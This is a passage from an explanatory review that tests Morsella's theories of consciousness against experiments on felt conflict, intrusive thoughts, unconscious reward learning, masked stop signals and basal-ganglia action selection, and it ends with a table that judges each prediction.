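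This change makes the theory easier to test, because researchers don't have to count response systems before running an experiment. But it weakens the original explanation. The 2005 theory held that pain and hunger need a shared conscious field because the systems that produce them have no other way to influence an action together. Two finger movements planned by the same system don't have this problem. Morsella could say that the mechanisms for moving left and moving right are themselves encapsulated from each other, which is roughly how passive frame theory describes action mechanisms. The large response systems would then matter much less to the theory than they did at first.

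### Urges to make a mistake

In the same year, Morsella, Wilson and colleagues studied felt conflict with two standard laboratory tasks. The first was the Stroop task, published in 1935, in which people see a colour word and have to name the colour of its letters. If the word RED appears in blue, the correct answer is "blue", but adults read so automatically that "red" comes to mind too. According to *Metacognition of Working Memory Performance*, such a mismatch usually causes more errors, slower responses and stronger reported urges to make a mistake.

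Morsella, Wilson and colleagues measured these urges by asking people, after each trial, to rate on an eight-point scale how strongly they had felt inclined to make an error. The ratings were higher when the word and the colour disagreed. But *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, a review of this research, points out that the participants could see the disagreement. They might have based their high ratings on how difficult a mismatched word looked, rather than on any urge they felt.

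The second task was designed to deal with this problem. In a flanker task, people respond to the middle item in a row and try to ignore the items on either side. This version used four letters and two buttons. S and M called for the left button, and P and H called for the right one. The outer letters differ from the middle letter in both SSMSS and SSPSS, but they call for a different button only in SSPSS. Only SSPSS therefore creates a conflict between responses. People reported stronger urges to err on rows like SSPSS.

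That result fits Morsella's view that the brain can settle perceptual conflicts unconsciously, as it does in the McGurk effect, while people feel conflicts over what to do. However, the wording of the question favors this result. Someone who responds to the outer letters of SSMSS still presses the left button, which is correct, so they should report little urge to err even if the clash between the letters bothered them a lot. An experimenter would have to ask about perceptual conflict separately to find out whether people feel it.

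The article contained seven experiments, according to San Francisco State University's *Publications*, a list of the laboratory's work. Some of the other results are harder to dismiss. Participants could give consistent ratings of difficulty, competition and control from one trial to the next, and the pattern was similar when they answered silently instead of aloud. Few of them worked out what was producing the feelings, and more should have if they had simply been rating how mismatched the display looked.

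### Activity in the wrong hand

Independent researchers have since compared the ratings with muscle activity. *Introspection about backward crosstalk in dual-task performance* describes an experiment in which Questienne, Atas and colleagues collected urge-to-err ratings and recorded electrical activity from the hand that should not have responded. This method can detect the start of a response too weak to press a button.

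People reported stronger urges on trials where they had responded more slowly, and the ratings rose much more steeply with response time when the muscles of the wrong hand had become active. People can roughly tell how long they took to respond, so they might have inferred from a slow response that they had been tempted by the wrong one. But if they had judged only by their slowness, slight activity in the wrong hand should have made no difference.

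This is probably the best reason to take the ratings seriously. It suggests that when people report an urge to press the wrong button, they are often reporting something that has begun to happen in their bodies. It doesn't show whether they feel the competing plan before it reaches the muscles, as passive frame theory suggests, or the slight twitch that it causes. The 2009 conflicts, during which people stayed still, seem to favour the first possibility, but only if their muscles were also inactive.

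### Thoughts that people try not to have

The laboratory later took up a different method, the reflexive imagery task, which is now its main one according to its publication list. Experimenters tell participants not to think of the name of a picture they are about to see. When a drawing of a cat appears, for example, participants very often hear "cat" in their heads anyway, and they report when this happens.

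Yankulova, Zacher and colleagues (2022), in *Insuppressible cognitions in the reflexive imagery task*, trace the idea partly to the German psychologist Narziss Ach. Ach observed in 1905 that a person who has prepared to divide and then hears "two and two" will think "one", whereas a person who has prepared to subtract will think "zero". After this preparation, the stimulus is enough to bring the answer to mind. The reflexive imagery task reverses this by asking people to prepare *not* to do something and then showing them a stimulus that makes them do it.

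Unlike the Stroop and flanker experiments, this task mainly concerns encapsulation. If passive frame theory is right, a picture should be able to make someone think of a word against their wishes without making them say it. As predicted, people told not to think "cat" often think it but can refrain from saying it aloud.

Heredia Cedillo and colleagues give a rate of roughly half of trials, even when the picture appears only at the edge of vision and the person is busy with a flanker task. Other versions produce quite different rates:

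| What people tried not to do | How often they did it anyway |
|---|---|
| Name a picture at the edge of vision during a flanker task | About half of trials |
| Name a picture that appeared for under a fifth of a second, or with six other drawings around it | About half of trials |
| Name a picture while silently repeating "da, da, da" to block the name | More than 80% of trials |
| Name a picture and count the letters in its name | Both on about 30% of trials |
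| Turn a word into Pig Latin | About 40% of trials |

Pig Latin is a children's game in which a player moves the first sound of a word to the end and adds "ay", so that "cat" becomes "atcay". Participants converted words this way on about 40% of trials while trying not to. This is the most surprising entry in the table because they had only just practised the conversion, whereas reading a word or naming a cat is a lifelong habit. Yankulova and colleagues also report unwanted mental rotation, unwanted chess imagery and unwanted insights, such as thinking of "candle" after seeing WAX and FLAME.

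### Strong and weak associations

One experiment tested what makes an unwanted thought more likely. Participants learned two made-up words for each of six nonsense objects. One word appeared with the object 60 times and the other 10 or 20 times. The participants then saw the objects again and tried not to think of either word. On average, the well-practised word came to mind on 52% of trials and the other word on 21%.

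Heredia Cedillo and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.021), with an effect size of 0.56 standard deviations. Their figures imply about 20 participants, since a test statistic of 2.51 divided by the square root of 20 gives 0.56. The same figures give a wide 95% confidence interval for the difference, from about 5 to 57 percentage points. The experiment is decent evidence that practice matters, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

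Participants also varied widely. They thought of the well-practised words on 52% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard deviation would have been about 0.29 if people's rates had been spread evenly between never and always, and the largest possible value with that average is about 0.50. A figure of 0.40 therefore suggests that many participants thought of the word on nearly every trial or on hardly any, so the average may describe most of them poorly.

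This matters because the laboratory often calls the effect "insuppressible". Some people may be quite good at keeping a word out of mind, while others may not be trying very hard or may have a stricter idea of what counts as thinking a word. The average rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Nor does it show whether trying makes any difference, because that requires knowing how often people name the picture to themselves when they receive no instruction. If they did so on 90% of trials, a rate of 50% with the instruction would mean that the intention not to name it had prevented many of the thoughts, which would count against strict encapsulation. If they did so on only 20% of trials, the instruction itself would seem to be causing thoughts, much as being told not to picture a white bear tends to make people picture one.

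Yankulova and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. They mention the views that people bring about the forbidden thought by repeatedly checking for it, and that hearing the word "add" in "do not add these numbers" is enough to prepare a person to add. They stress instead that the effect is involuntary on all these accounts. That is true, but the result supports passive frame theory in particular only if encapsulation explains it better than the alternatives do.

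### Can the reports be trusted?

The task relies entirely on what people report, because nobody else can hear the word "cat" in a participant's head. A helpful participant might also guess that the experimenter is hoping for failures. Yankulova and colleagues address these concerns with several findings.

In one experiment, people had to report whether the unwanted name rhymed with a word they were holding in mind, and they were right more than 80% of the time. In another, they tried not to count small groups of dots, and the counts they reported were about 90% accurate. These results show that people had the name or the number available, but not when it became available, since a person who expects to be asked about a rhyme has a reason to recall the name.

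The effect is more common for pictures with common names than for pictures with rare ones, and more common for words and visual images than for imagined smells and tastes. People making up reports to please the experimenter would be unlikely to produce these patterns. But the patterns would also appear if people were retrieving the names on purpose, because common names are easier to retrieve. The best argument against deliberate naming is speed. In one study, participants described the thought as "immediate" on 71% of trials, and the effect persists when a second task leaves them little opportunity for strategy. These findings make it unlikely that people invented their reports entirely, but leave more doubt about how involuntary each thought was.

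Many reflexes habituate, meaning that they weaken when the same stimulus is repeated. If a picture brings its name to mind in a reflex-like way, the name should therefore come to mind less often after many repetitions. Morsella lists a 2016 article that presents habituation as evidence that high-level thoughts behave like reflexes, and a 2023 article by Elsabbagh and colleagues that extends the claim to mental arithmetic, which seems very unlike a knee jerk. But people could also report fewer thoughts over time because they have become better at the task or bored with reporting. The usual way to tell is to present a new stimulus, which should restore the response if it had habituated but not if the participant was bored.

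Yankulova and colleagues report that the effect doesn't occur with masked words that people can't consciously see, with operations of the autonomic nervous system, or with emotions. For example, being told not to feel ecstatic doesn't make anyone ecstatic. The researchers think this pattern fits a theory that connects the conscious field with skeletal muscle, and it does. But people can't make themselves ecstatic on purpose either, so the task may only be able to trigger things that people could have done deliberately.

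### The work of 2025 and 2026

Li, Bui and colleagues (2026) study how external stimuli influence voluntary thoughts, and at least five other related articles were in press that year. Brauer and colleagues return to habituation and discuss what it may mean for mental illness, where unwanted thoughts can be much more troublesome than in these experiments. White and colleagues use the reflexive imagery task to elicit unwanted music. Cook, Geisler and Morsella report that a picture's visual salience, roughly how much it stands out, influences the imagery it produces. Pathak and colleagues study how deeply people process distractors.

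The fifth article is the closest to the experiments of 2009. Taylor and Morsella use a go/no-go task, in which people respond to one signal and hold back when they see another, to ask whether people need to carry out an action to feel an urge towards it. The question is useful for both theories because an urge that people feel only after moving could be a by-product of the movement, and would come too late to help settle whether to move.

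Morsella is an author of all these articles and of nearly all the reflexive imagery studies. It is reasonable for a laboratory to develop its own method, and years of related experiments have given this one a chance to notice problems. But the same people have chosen the stimuli, written the instructions and interpreted the reports, and the results are supposed to support their theory. A few large replications by researchers who doubt the theory would now be more useful than another dozen variations. Urge-to-err ratings are less affected by this problem because other groups have adopted them.

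### Feeling a conflict and needing to feel it

Even if all of the ratings are accurate, they don't test the main claim of supramodular interaction theory. Morsella and Poehlman write in *The inevitable contrast* that incompatible plans for skeletal muscle "reliably influence consciousness". The experiments support that statement, which describes an effect of conflict on consciousness. The theory also requires consciousness to affect what people do.

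An epiphenomenalist could accept every result in this line of research. The competition between "red" and "blue" might cause both a slow answer and a felt urge, while the urge plays no part in how the brain resolves the competition.

Poehlman and colleagues claim that some processes *cannot* occur without conscious states. To test this, an experimenter has to vary awareness, but the Stroop, flanker and finger experiments vary the conflict and measure the feeling as a result. Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche came closer to such a test in *Feeling the Conflict*, where people adjusted their behaviour after trials on which they had experienced a conflict, including some trials that contained no conflict.

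Under chronic engagement, conflict should change the contents of an existing conscious field, and a difference between two ratings is the right kind of evidence for that. But other theories can predict the same difference. A workspace theorist, for example, can say that a conflict over action attracts the brain's control systems, which makes the conflict widely available and therefore conscious. Finger ratings don't favour either explanation. The smooth-muscle comparison might, because workspace theory gives no particular reason to expect the type of muscle to matter.

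### One experiment out of forty-five

In their October 2026 review, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige classified 12 theoretical accounts by whether each makes predictions about ten measurable things, including the number of competing plans, how incompatible the plans are and whether people are conscious of conflicts confined to the autonomic nervous system. They also sorted experiments by what participants experienced.

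Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige's main sample contained 45 experiments from 23 publications. Of these, 32 used neutral visual material, 4 used neutral material for other senses, 7 involved conflict over skeletal muscle, and 1 concerned a state inside the body. Only one involved conflict in a system under autonomic control, and it came from Morsella's own work. The researchers chose the sample to cover influential theories, so the counts don't describe the whole field, but they give a fair idea of how little anyone has tested the boundary on which Morsella's theory depends.

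Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige identify purely autonomic conflict as the clearest point at which theories may really disagree. They read predictive processing and higher-order theories as opposing Morsella's here. Predictive processing treats perception as the brain's best guess about the causes of its signals, including signals from inside the body. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige recommend asking supporters of both to confirm this reading before anyone treats a result as a defeat for either view.

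The two reviewers coded the theories separately and agreed on 115 of 120 classifications. Because both co-wrote the review, they present this agreement as a check on consistency, not as independent confirmation. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, they code supramodular interaction theory as predicting that the incompatibility of plans matters for conscious access, and passive frame theory as implying that it doesn't. But Morsella held in 2005 that response systems contribute to the conscious field with or without conflict, so it is doubtful that the two theories differ on this point.

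### A study that could run now, and one that can't

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige propose an experiment with 120 participants. Each person would have three responses available in both conditions, but could perform all three together, using different parts of the body, in only one of them. In the other, the responses would compete for the same body part. Meanwhile, participants would be shown pictures of neutral faces faint enough to be close to the limit of what people can see. The researchers would use both ratings and a pattern of brain activity that doesn't require a report to measure whether people saw the faces. They would also record heart activity, sweating, breathing and pupil size.

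Because the number of responses never changes in this design, a difference between conditions would have to come from the incompatibility of the responses. The sample would give about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, compared with about 25% for an experiment with 20 people, like the one on strong and weak associations.

The result's implications for Morsella's theories are less clear. The experiment mainly tests whether competition between responses changes people's ability to see a faint face. His theories predict that people will feel the competition, but they give no obvious reason why it should make an unrelated face easier or harder to see. Asking participants to rate their urges as well would be easy and would test his claims more directly.

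They also disclose that three of their ten measures, including the number of competing plans and how incompatible those plans are, overlap with a theoretical framework they developed in a companion paper. When they recoded the theories using the categories of ConTraSt, an independent database of consciousness experiments, every category had at least one theory that addressed it. The gaps they found therefore depend partly on which measures they chose. A second proposed study, which adds happy and unhappy faces, would test a hypothesis from their framework that none of the theories they coded has stated. Their interest in this framework helps explain why the first experiments on their list are not the ones that would be most informative about Morsella's theory, though it doesn't make the proposals bad.

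The most informative experiment would set two autonomic processes against each other, with no skeletal muscle involved, and test whether the person was conscious of the conflict. Researchers can't run it until they can detect awareness of internal bodily states without a report. Researchers studying sight and hearing developed such measures by comparing brain activity with reports and then removing the need to report. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige therefore want researchers to validate a similar measure for internal states before running the experiment.

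## Experiments on reward, inhibition and conflict without awareness

Researchers still have to ask people whether they are aware of a state inside the body, but they can hide a picture from someone looking straight at it and test whether it still affects what the person does. Such experiments test Morsella's theory more directly than ratings of felt conflict do, because he predicted in 2005 that nobody can unconsciously work for a reward or unconsciously suppress an urge.

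### How researchers hide a picture

In masking, an experimenter flashes a picture for a few hundredths of a second, with a jumbled pattern in the same place just before and just after it. Many people report seeing only the pattern. They would usually notice the same flash on a blank screen, so the pattern must interfere with how the brain processes the picture. In another method, continuous flash suppression, the experimenter shows rapidly changing patterns to one eye and a steady picture to the other. The picture can go unnoticed for seconds.

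To check that the picture really was hidden, researchers can ask people whether they saw it or make them guess what it was. These checks can disagree, because someone who reports seeing nothing may still guess correctly far more often than chance. Researchers often measure this ability with a statistic called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people say a picture was there when it was, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say so when it wasn't. The function *z* converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who says "yes" half the time in both cases has a *d′* of 0, while someone with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has a *d′* of about 1.05.

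*Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to check whether people were aware of a stimulus. Morsella's theory concerns what it is like to be in a state, so people's own reports seem more relevant. But someone who glimpsed a flash of gold might say they saw nothing because they weren't sure. A guessing test would catch this, though it might also classify someone as aware when their brain guided the guess without any experience, as seems to happen in blindsight. The most convincing results hold up under both checks.

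### Squeezing harder for an unseen pound

In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007), Pessiglione and six colleagues offered 18 people money for squeezing a handgrip. Each trial began with a masked picture of a pound or a penny, shown for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. The harder people then squeezed, the larger the share of the coin they expected to keep.

Participants squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, the pounds also produced a larger skin response, a sign of arousal, and more activity in the ventral pallidum, part of the basal ganglia, which are deep brain structures that help select actions. At 17 milliseconds, only the difference in grip remained.

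In a later test with the same masked coins, people reported seeing coins shown for 17 or 50 milliseconds on only about 5% of trials. However, only 6 of the 18 people guessed at chance at 50 milliseconds, so most had picked up something about the coin. All 18 were at chance at 17 milliseconds, so the 17-millisecond result is the best evidence that an unseen reward can affect effort, although neither the brain scans nor the skin measurements support it.

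Other researchers have reported similar effects. According to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on animal sentience, people worked harder after being shown hidden pictures of more valuable food. In an older study, former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing.

### Did two response systems interact?

Morsella predicted that an unseen incentive can't make people perform an instrumental act more or less often. Squeezing is an instrumental act and a pound is an incentive, so the experiment seems to contradict this prediction. He also said that *any* unconscious interaction between response systems would falsify his theory.

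Money's absence from Morsella's list of nine basic incentives is a weak defense of his theory, because food is on the list and hidden pictures of food had a similar effect. A more promising defense is that the participants had already decided to squeeze for money. The hidden coin only changed how hard they squeezed, and Morsella allowed that hidden stimuli can strengthen an act a person is already motivated to perform. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* adds that nobody knows whether the effect would occur if people had to discover the task for themselves through reward.

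Fatigue complicates this defence. Pessiglione found that grip force declined over the session, probably because people's muscles tired. Squeezing harder for an unseen pound coin may therefore have meant overriding some fatigue, and reactions to tired muscles are on Morsella's list. But nobody measured how tired the participants felt, so this is only a possibility.

A defender of the theory could also argue that the unseen coin produced a *felt* eagerness. Morsella held that people are conscious of their urges but not necessarily of what causes them. If an unseen pound makes someone feel keener, that feeling could influence the squeeze through the conscious field in the usual way.

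*Splitting Motivation* describes an experiment that counts against this explanation. The researchers flashed the hidden coin to one side of the visual field, so it mainly reached one half of the brain. People squeezed harder for larger sums only with the hand controlled by that half. According to passive frame theory, every action mechanism has access to the whole conscious field, so a general feeling of eagerness should have been available to both hands. An effect on only one hand looks more like a local influence that bypassed the field.

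These experiments probably show an incentive affecting an instrumental act without consciousness, which is enough to refute the prediction as Morsella worded it. They don't show one system unconsciously overriding another, as when hunger keeps someone's fingers around a hot plate, because squeezing for money involves little conflict. A revised theory could require consciousness only when systems prompt incompatible acts, but this would be a narrower claim than the one he made in 2005.

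### Learning from unseen symbols

Morsella also predicted that people can't unconsciously learn to do something because it brings a reward. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 20 people were shown masked symbols and decided each time whether to take a risk. Taking the risk won them a pound after one symbol, lost them a pound after another, and had no effect after a third. Because the participants couldn't see the symbols, the researchers told them to follow their intuition.

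By the end, people chose correctly about 63% of the time. They also preferred the winning symbols to the losing ones when they saw them unmasked. In a separate test, they judged whether two masked symbols were the same or different and were right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

Pessiglione and colleagues modelled the learning with a simple rule. After each result, the value *Q* of a symbol moves part of the way towards the reward *r*:

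new *Q* = old *Q* + *α*(*r* − old *Q*)

Here *α* is the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, a symbol's value starts at 0, rises to 0.10 after a win of one pound, and rises to 0.19 after a second win. Activity in the ventral striatum, another part of the basal ganglia, followed these values, as it does when people learn from symbols they can see. The rule doesn't require anyone to understand the task, which made unconscious learning seem plausible.

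The researchers rightly excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts. Their winnings show how much even partial visibility helps.

Most later experiments have contradicted the 2008 finding. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, found that learning depended on how well people could tell the cues apart. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, repeated the 2008 task with a more sensitive design and found no learning. They then used continuous flash suppression, which let the hidden picture, the action and the reward overlap in time, and replaced the money with a more basic kind of reward, but people still didn't learn.

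In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020) carried out a registered replication, for which researchers commit to their methods and analysis in advance. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in a database of replications, lists it as a failed replication.

Two experiments in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) support the original finding. People could learn from hidden cues as long as they were attending to the right place. Inattention could explain some of the failures, but it is unlikely to explain those in experiments that put the hidden symbol where people were already looking.

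In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) checked awareness after every trial and discarded the trials on which people judged the symbol's symmetry correctly and with any confidence. In the remaining trials, from 25 people, the average *d′* for learning was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends to about 0.17, roughly a quarter of the 0.7 that they estimated for Pessiglione and colleagues' 2008 experiment. A very small effect is still possible, but not one as large as in the 2008 experiment.

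This result is the best evidence for any of Morsella's 2005 predictions, but it doesn't favour his theory over its rivals. Skora and colleagues explain it by saying that instrumental learning has to combine information over time and across distant brain regions, and a global workspace theorist would say the same.

### When even habits fail

Another test in the 2024 experiment produced a result that is harder to reconcile with Morsella's theory. People first learned how to respond to clearly visible symbols, which they did easily (*d′* = 2.90). When the researchers then masked the same symbols, performance fell to chance, even though people had already learned what each symbol called for.

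Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) asked in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* whether more practice would help. Over 400 trials, participants learned to take or pass up symbols that stood for two brands of ice cream, until they responded correctly about 98% of the time. The researchers then changed which ice cream was worth collecting, so the old habit was right for some symbols and wrong for others.

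When people could see the symbols, their habits clearly affected their choices. They correctly took 86% of the symbols they had always taken, but only 54% of those they had learned to pass up and now had to take. With masked symbols the figures were 46% and 44%, so the symbols triggered neither the habit nor the newly correct response.

Morsella had said that people can unconsciously perform a painless act they have already learned, so his theory gives no reason to expect the habit to fail. A simpler explanation is that masking leaves too weak a signal to guide this kind of choice. If so, the same weakness might explain why people can't learn from masked symbols, and the learning results would be weaker evidence about consciousness than they seem.

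To support Morsella's theory in particular, an experiment must show that a hidden stimulus works within one response system but fails to connect two. Fear learning might provide the comparison, since his theory allows it to happen unconsciously. In *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, people's skin responses distinguished between masked pictures that they couldn't identify. But Skora and colleagues cite more recent evidence that learned fear needs awareness too. If they are right, Morsella misplaced the line between processes that need awareness and those that don't.

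### Hidden words and endurance

Morsella's most distinctive prediction was that hidden words such as "endure" can't raise people's tolerance of cold or noise. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, although a simple one would need only a masked word, ice water and a stopwatch.

He needed a limit like this because social psychologists had reported that hidden influences on behaviour were surprisingly powerful. In a 1996 experiment by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows, people unscrambled sentences that contained words associated with old age, and then walked more slowly down a corridor. They could see the words but were unaware of their influence. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with infrared sensors in place of a stopwatch and found no slowing. In a follow-up, people walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to.

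Morsella also cited a 2001 experiment by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio as evidence that people can acquire likes and dislikes unconsciously. In their task, people watch for certain targets while other pictures appear alongside pleasant or unpleasant ones. A replication across many laboratories, with 1,478 participants, found a small effect when the researchers excluded "aware" participants by the original rule, and none when they used any of three other rules. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) re-examined that replication in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*

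Morsella's theory doesn't depend on these findings, since he used them only to show how much happens without consciousness. But their failure to replicate makes his prediction less impressive, because if hidden words barely affect how people walk, we would already expect them not to help anyone withstand ice water.

Experiments on physical effort come closest to the missing test, and their results tend to count against the theory. *Measuring anhedonia* describes earlier work in which hidden words such as "exert" and "vigorous" prepared people for forceful action, and made them put in more effort when a visible positive word followed. *Maximal Voluntary Force Strengthened by the Enhancement of Motor System State* (Takarada and Nozaki, 2014) found that a similar combination raised people's maximum grip strength. *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger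 force exertion* (Takarada and Nozaki, 2018) compared barely visible effort words with fully visible ones. A later review, *Enhancing human strength via neural modulation*, reports benefits even when the contractions are tiring. However, in most of this work people could plainly see the positive words, and the barely visible words were not necessarily invisible.

Anthony Blanchfield, James Hardy and Samuele Marcora (2014) tested people who cycled until they were exhausted. Thirteen cyclists lasted about three minutes longer when the researchers flashed hidden happy faces instead of sad ones. In a second experiment, a single cyclist lasted longer with hidden action words than with hidden words about inaction. If these results are correct, they contradict Morsella's prediction that hidden words can't weaken reactions to muscle fatigue. It is far from certain that they are correct, because there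 were so few participants and the results were only just statistically significant.

The cyclists also reported that the effort felt easier, so a defender of the theory could say that the hidden stimuli changed a conscious feeling, which then allowed them to continue. But this explanation conflicts with Morsella's prediction that hidden words can't help someone keep a hand in ice water. If hidden words can change how strongly people feel fatigue or determination, they should be able to help.

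### Hidden signals to stop

In experiments by Simon van Gaal and colleagues, people pressed a button when a certain shape appeared, unless a stop signal came just before it. Sometimes the researchers masked the stop signal. According to Skora and colleagues, these hidden signals activated areas at the front of the brain involved in self-control and made people respond more slowly or occasionally not at all.

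This doesn't contradict the 2005 theory. Morsella thought nobody could unconsciously suppress bodily tendencies such as blinking, scratching and inhaling. Pressing a button on instruction isn't such a tendency, and the instrumental system could handle both the press and its cancellation.

The results are harder to fit with the later versions of the theory, which extend it to conflicts between two button presses. In passive frame theory, plans can jointly influence an act only if the relevant contents are in the conscious field. A delayed press seems to reflect two plans, one to press and one not to, even though the person was not aware of any reason to stop.

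Skora and colleagues suggest two reasons why van Gaal's hidden stop signals worked when their own hidden symbols did not. Van Gaal's participants only had to interrupt a default response, whereas Skora's had to choose between approaching and avoiding on every trial. Van Gaal's participants also saw visible stop signals among the hidden ones, which may have kept them prepared to stop. Unconscious signals may therefore be able to inhibit an act but not guide a choice between acts, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that people need consciousness to resist.

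An experimenter could test this with an example from Morsella's list by training people to withhold a blink when they see a signal before a puff of air, and then masking the signal. If the masked signal reduced blinking, that would be strong evidence against the 2005 theory.

### Adjusting after an unseen conflict

People usually handle a conflict better if they have just dealt with another one. Suppose a misleading arrow slows people's responses by 60 milliseconds after an easy trial, but by only 40 after another misleading arrow. The 20-millisecond difference measures how much they have adjusted.

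Researchers disagree about whether people make this adjustment after conflicts they haven't noticed. In 2003, Wilfried Kunde found that participants adjusted only when the misleading arrow was visible. In 2010, Simon van Gaal, Victor Lamme and Richard Ridderinkhof reported that participants also adjusted after masked arrows.

In *Feeling the Conflict*, Desender and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these findings. They masked the misleading arrows and asked people after each response whether they had felt a conflict. People adjusted after trials on which they had felt one, even though they hadn't seen what caused it. Adjustment may therefore depend more on feeling a conflict than on seeing its source.

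This fits a secondary role that Morsella gave to consciousness in 2005, when he suggested that felt strife indicates how difficult a plan is, so that people can choose an easier one next time. It is less clear that the feeling produces the adjustment, because a strong conflict would itself be both easier to notice and more likely to make people careful. Some people adjusted after feeling a conflict that wasn't there, which counts against this explanation, but a chance hesitation could have caused both the feeling and the caution.

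The same study helps passive frame theory account for hidden signals, since people may feel the pull of the wrong response without seeing the arrow. A good test would use only trials on which people felt no conflict. If the hidden arrow still slowed them, incompatible plans could affect one another even when people were conscious of neither the arrow nor the urge.

### Selecting an action without consciousness

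In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia solve almost the same problem that Morsella assigned to consciousness six years later. An animal has separate systems for feeding, escaping and other needs, and they must share one set of muscles. Ten such systems would need 90 one-way connections to inhibit one another directly. With a central selector they would need only 20, one to the selector and one back for each system.

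In their model, the basal ganglia inhibit every action by default. Each system sends a request whose strength reflects how urgent its action is. The request reduces the inhibition on that action, while a shared signal from the subthalamic nucleus increases the inhibition on all actions.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why the shared signal is useful. Suppose that each brake starts at 0.2 and falls by the strength of its own request. The shared signal adds 0.4 times the total of all requests to each brake. An action can go ahead when its brake reaches zero.

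| Action | Strength of request | Brake without shared signal | Brake with shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.6 | 0 (released) | 0 (released) |
| Flee | 0.3 | 0 (released) | 0.3 |
| Groom | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the shared signal, the animal only eats, instead of trying to eat and flee at once. Nothing in this process needs to be conscious. The modellers have also used their system to switch a small robot between behaviours.

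Competition between actions therefore doesn't in itself require consciousness. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note that Morsella's claim is narrower and covers only response systems that can't affect one another without consciousness. But feeding and escaping are response systems in his sense, so the model challenges the narrower claim too.

A defender might reply that the model selects a single action, whereas Morsella was explaining actions that several inclinations shape together. The reply fits an antelope that drinks warily beside a lion. It fits his favourite example less well, because someone who keeps hold of a hot plate is doing one of two incompatible things. A selector could produce that result by releasing "hold" and blocking "drop".

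The theory can survive if it gives the basal ganglia a role. Passive frame theory already says that an unconscious mechanism makes the choice, and the basal ganglia could be that mechanism. The theory's distinctive claim would then be that requests from different response systems reach the selector only through the conscious field. But the unseen coins affected activity in the ventral pallidum even when Pessiglione counted only cases in which people's guesses were at chance, which suggests that at least one kind of request can reach the selector without passing through the conscious field.

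### How far to trust the word "unaware"

All the positive findings depend on people having been unaware, and critics have become much more doubtful that they were. Many awareness checks are too weak. In the grip experiment, each person made 60 guesses at each duration and needed about 38 correct to count as better than chance. Someone with a true success rate of 58% would miss that threshold about three times in four and be classed as unaware. The "unaware" cases averaged 51% correct, which is reassuring about the group but doesn't show that every member of it saw nothing.

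Some awareness checks compare people's performance with the wrong standard. *How Does Awareness Modulate Goal-Directed and Stimulus-Driven Shifts of Attention* reports that people detected 59% of masked coins and treats this as no different from chance. But when there was no coin, they reported one only about 17% of the time. These averages give a *d′* of about 1.2, so evidently many participants could tell when a coin was there.

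In 2017 the psychologist David Shanks drew attention to a subtler problem. Researchers often test everyone's awareness, keep only those who score at chance, and then look for an effect in this group. But scores depend partly on luck, and people who score well below average have usually had bad luck. Suppose that true success rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between people. The best estimate of the true rate for someone who scores exactly 50% on a 60-trial test is then about 54%. Because of this regression to the mean, a group selected for being unaware will often be slightly aware.

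The grip experiment's analysis of chance-level cases has this weakness at 50 milliseconds, where it kept 6 of the 18 people. The weakness matters much less at 17 milliseconds, where no one was excluded.

Strict methods can also cause errors in the other direction. In a 2024 study, Skora and colleagues discarded trials on which people judged a symbol's symmetry confidently and correctly, but kept those on which they were confidently wrong. Someone who had learned the task with visible symbols and then mistook one symbol for the other would choose the wrong response, which would lower the average and could hide a small unconscious effect.

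These criticisms partly help Morsella, because the less people can do unconsciously, the fewer counterexamples he has to explain. But his theory also requires that unconscious processes can do a lot. Otherwise, interactions between response systems wouldn't be special in requiring consciousness. If people can't even follow a well-practised habit without consciously seeing the cue, perhaps nearly all flexible action requires awareness, whatever systems are involved. The criticisms don't affect his comparison with the pupil reflex and the McGurk effect, since neither depends on masking.

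### Predictions and results

The last three rows go beyond Morsella's specific predictions from 2005. They concern the later versions of his theory, the secondary role he gave to felt strife, and his general claim about response systems.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An unseen incentive can't change how much people perform an instrumental act | People squeezed harder for unseen pounds than for unseen pennies | Probably false as worded, though the task involved little conflict |
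| People can't unconsciously learn to act for a reward | An early success failed to replicate, and most later experiments found no learning | Supported, but other theories predict it too |
| People can unconsciously perform a painless act they have already learned | Masked symbols didn't trigger even well-practised habits | Not supported, unless the masked signal was too weak |
| People can't unconsciously suppress bodily tendencies such as blinking or inhaling | Masked stop signals slowed button presses, which aren't on the list | Untested |
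| Hidden words can't raise tolerance of cold or noise | No direct test | Untested |
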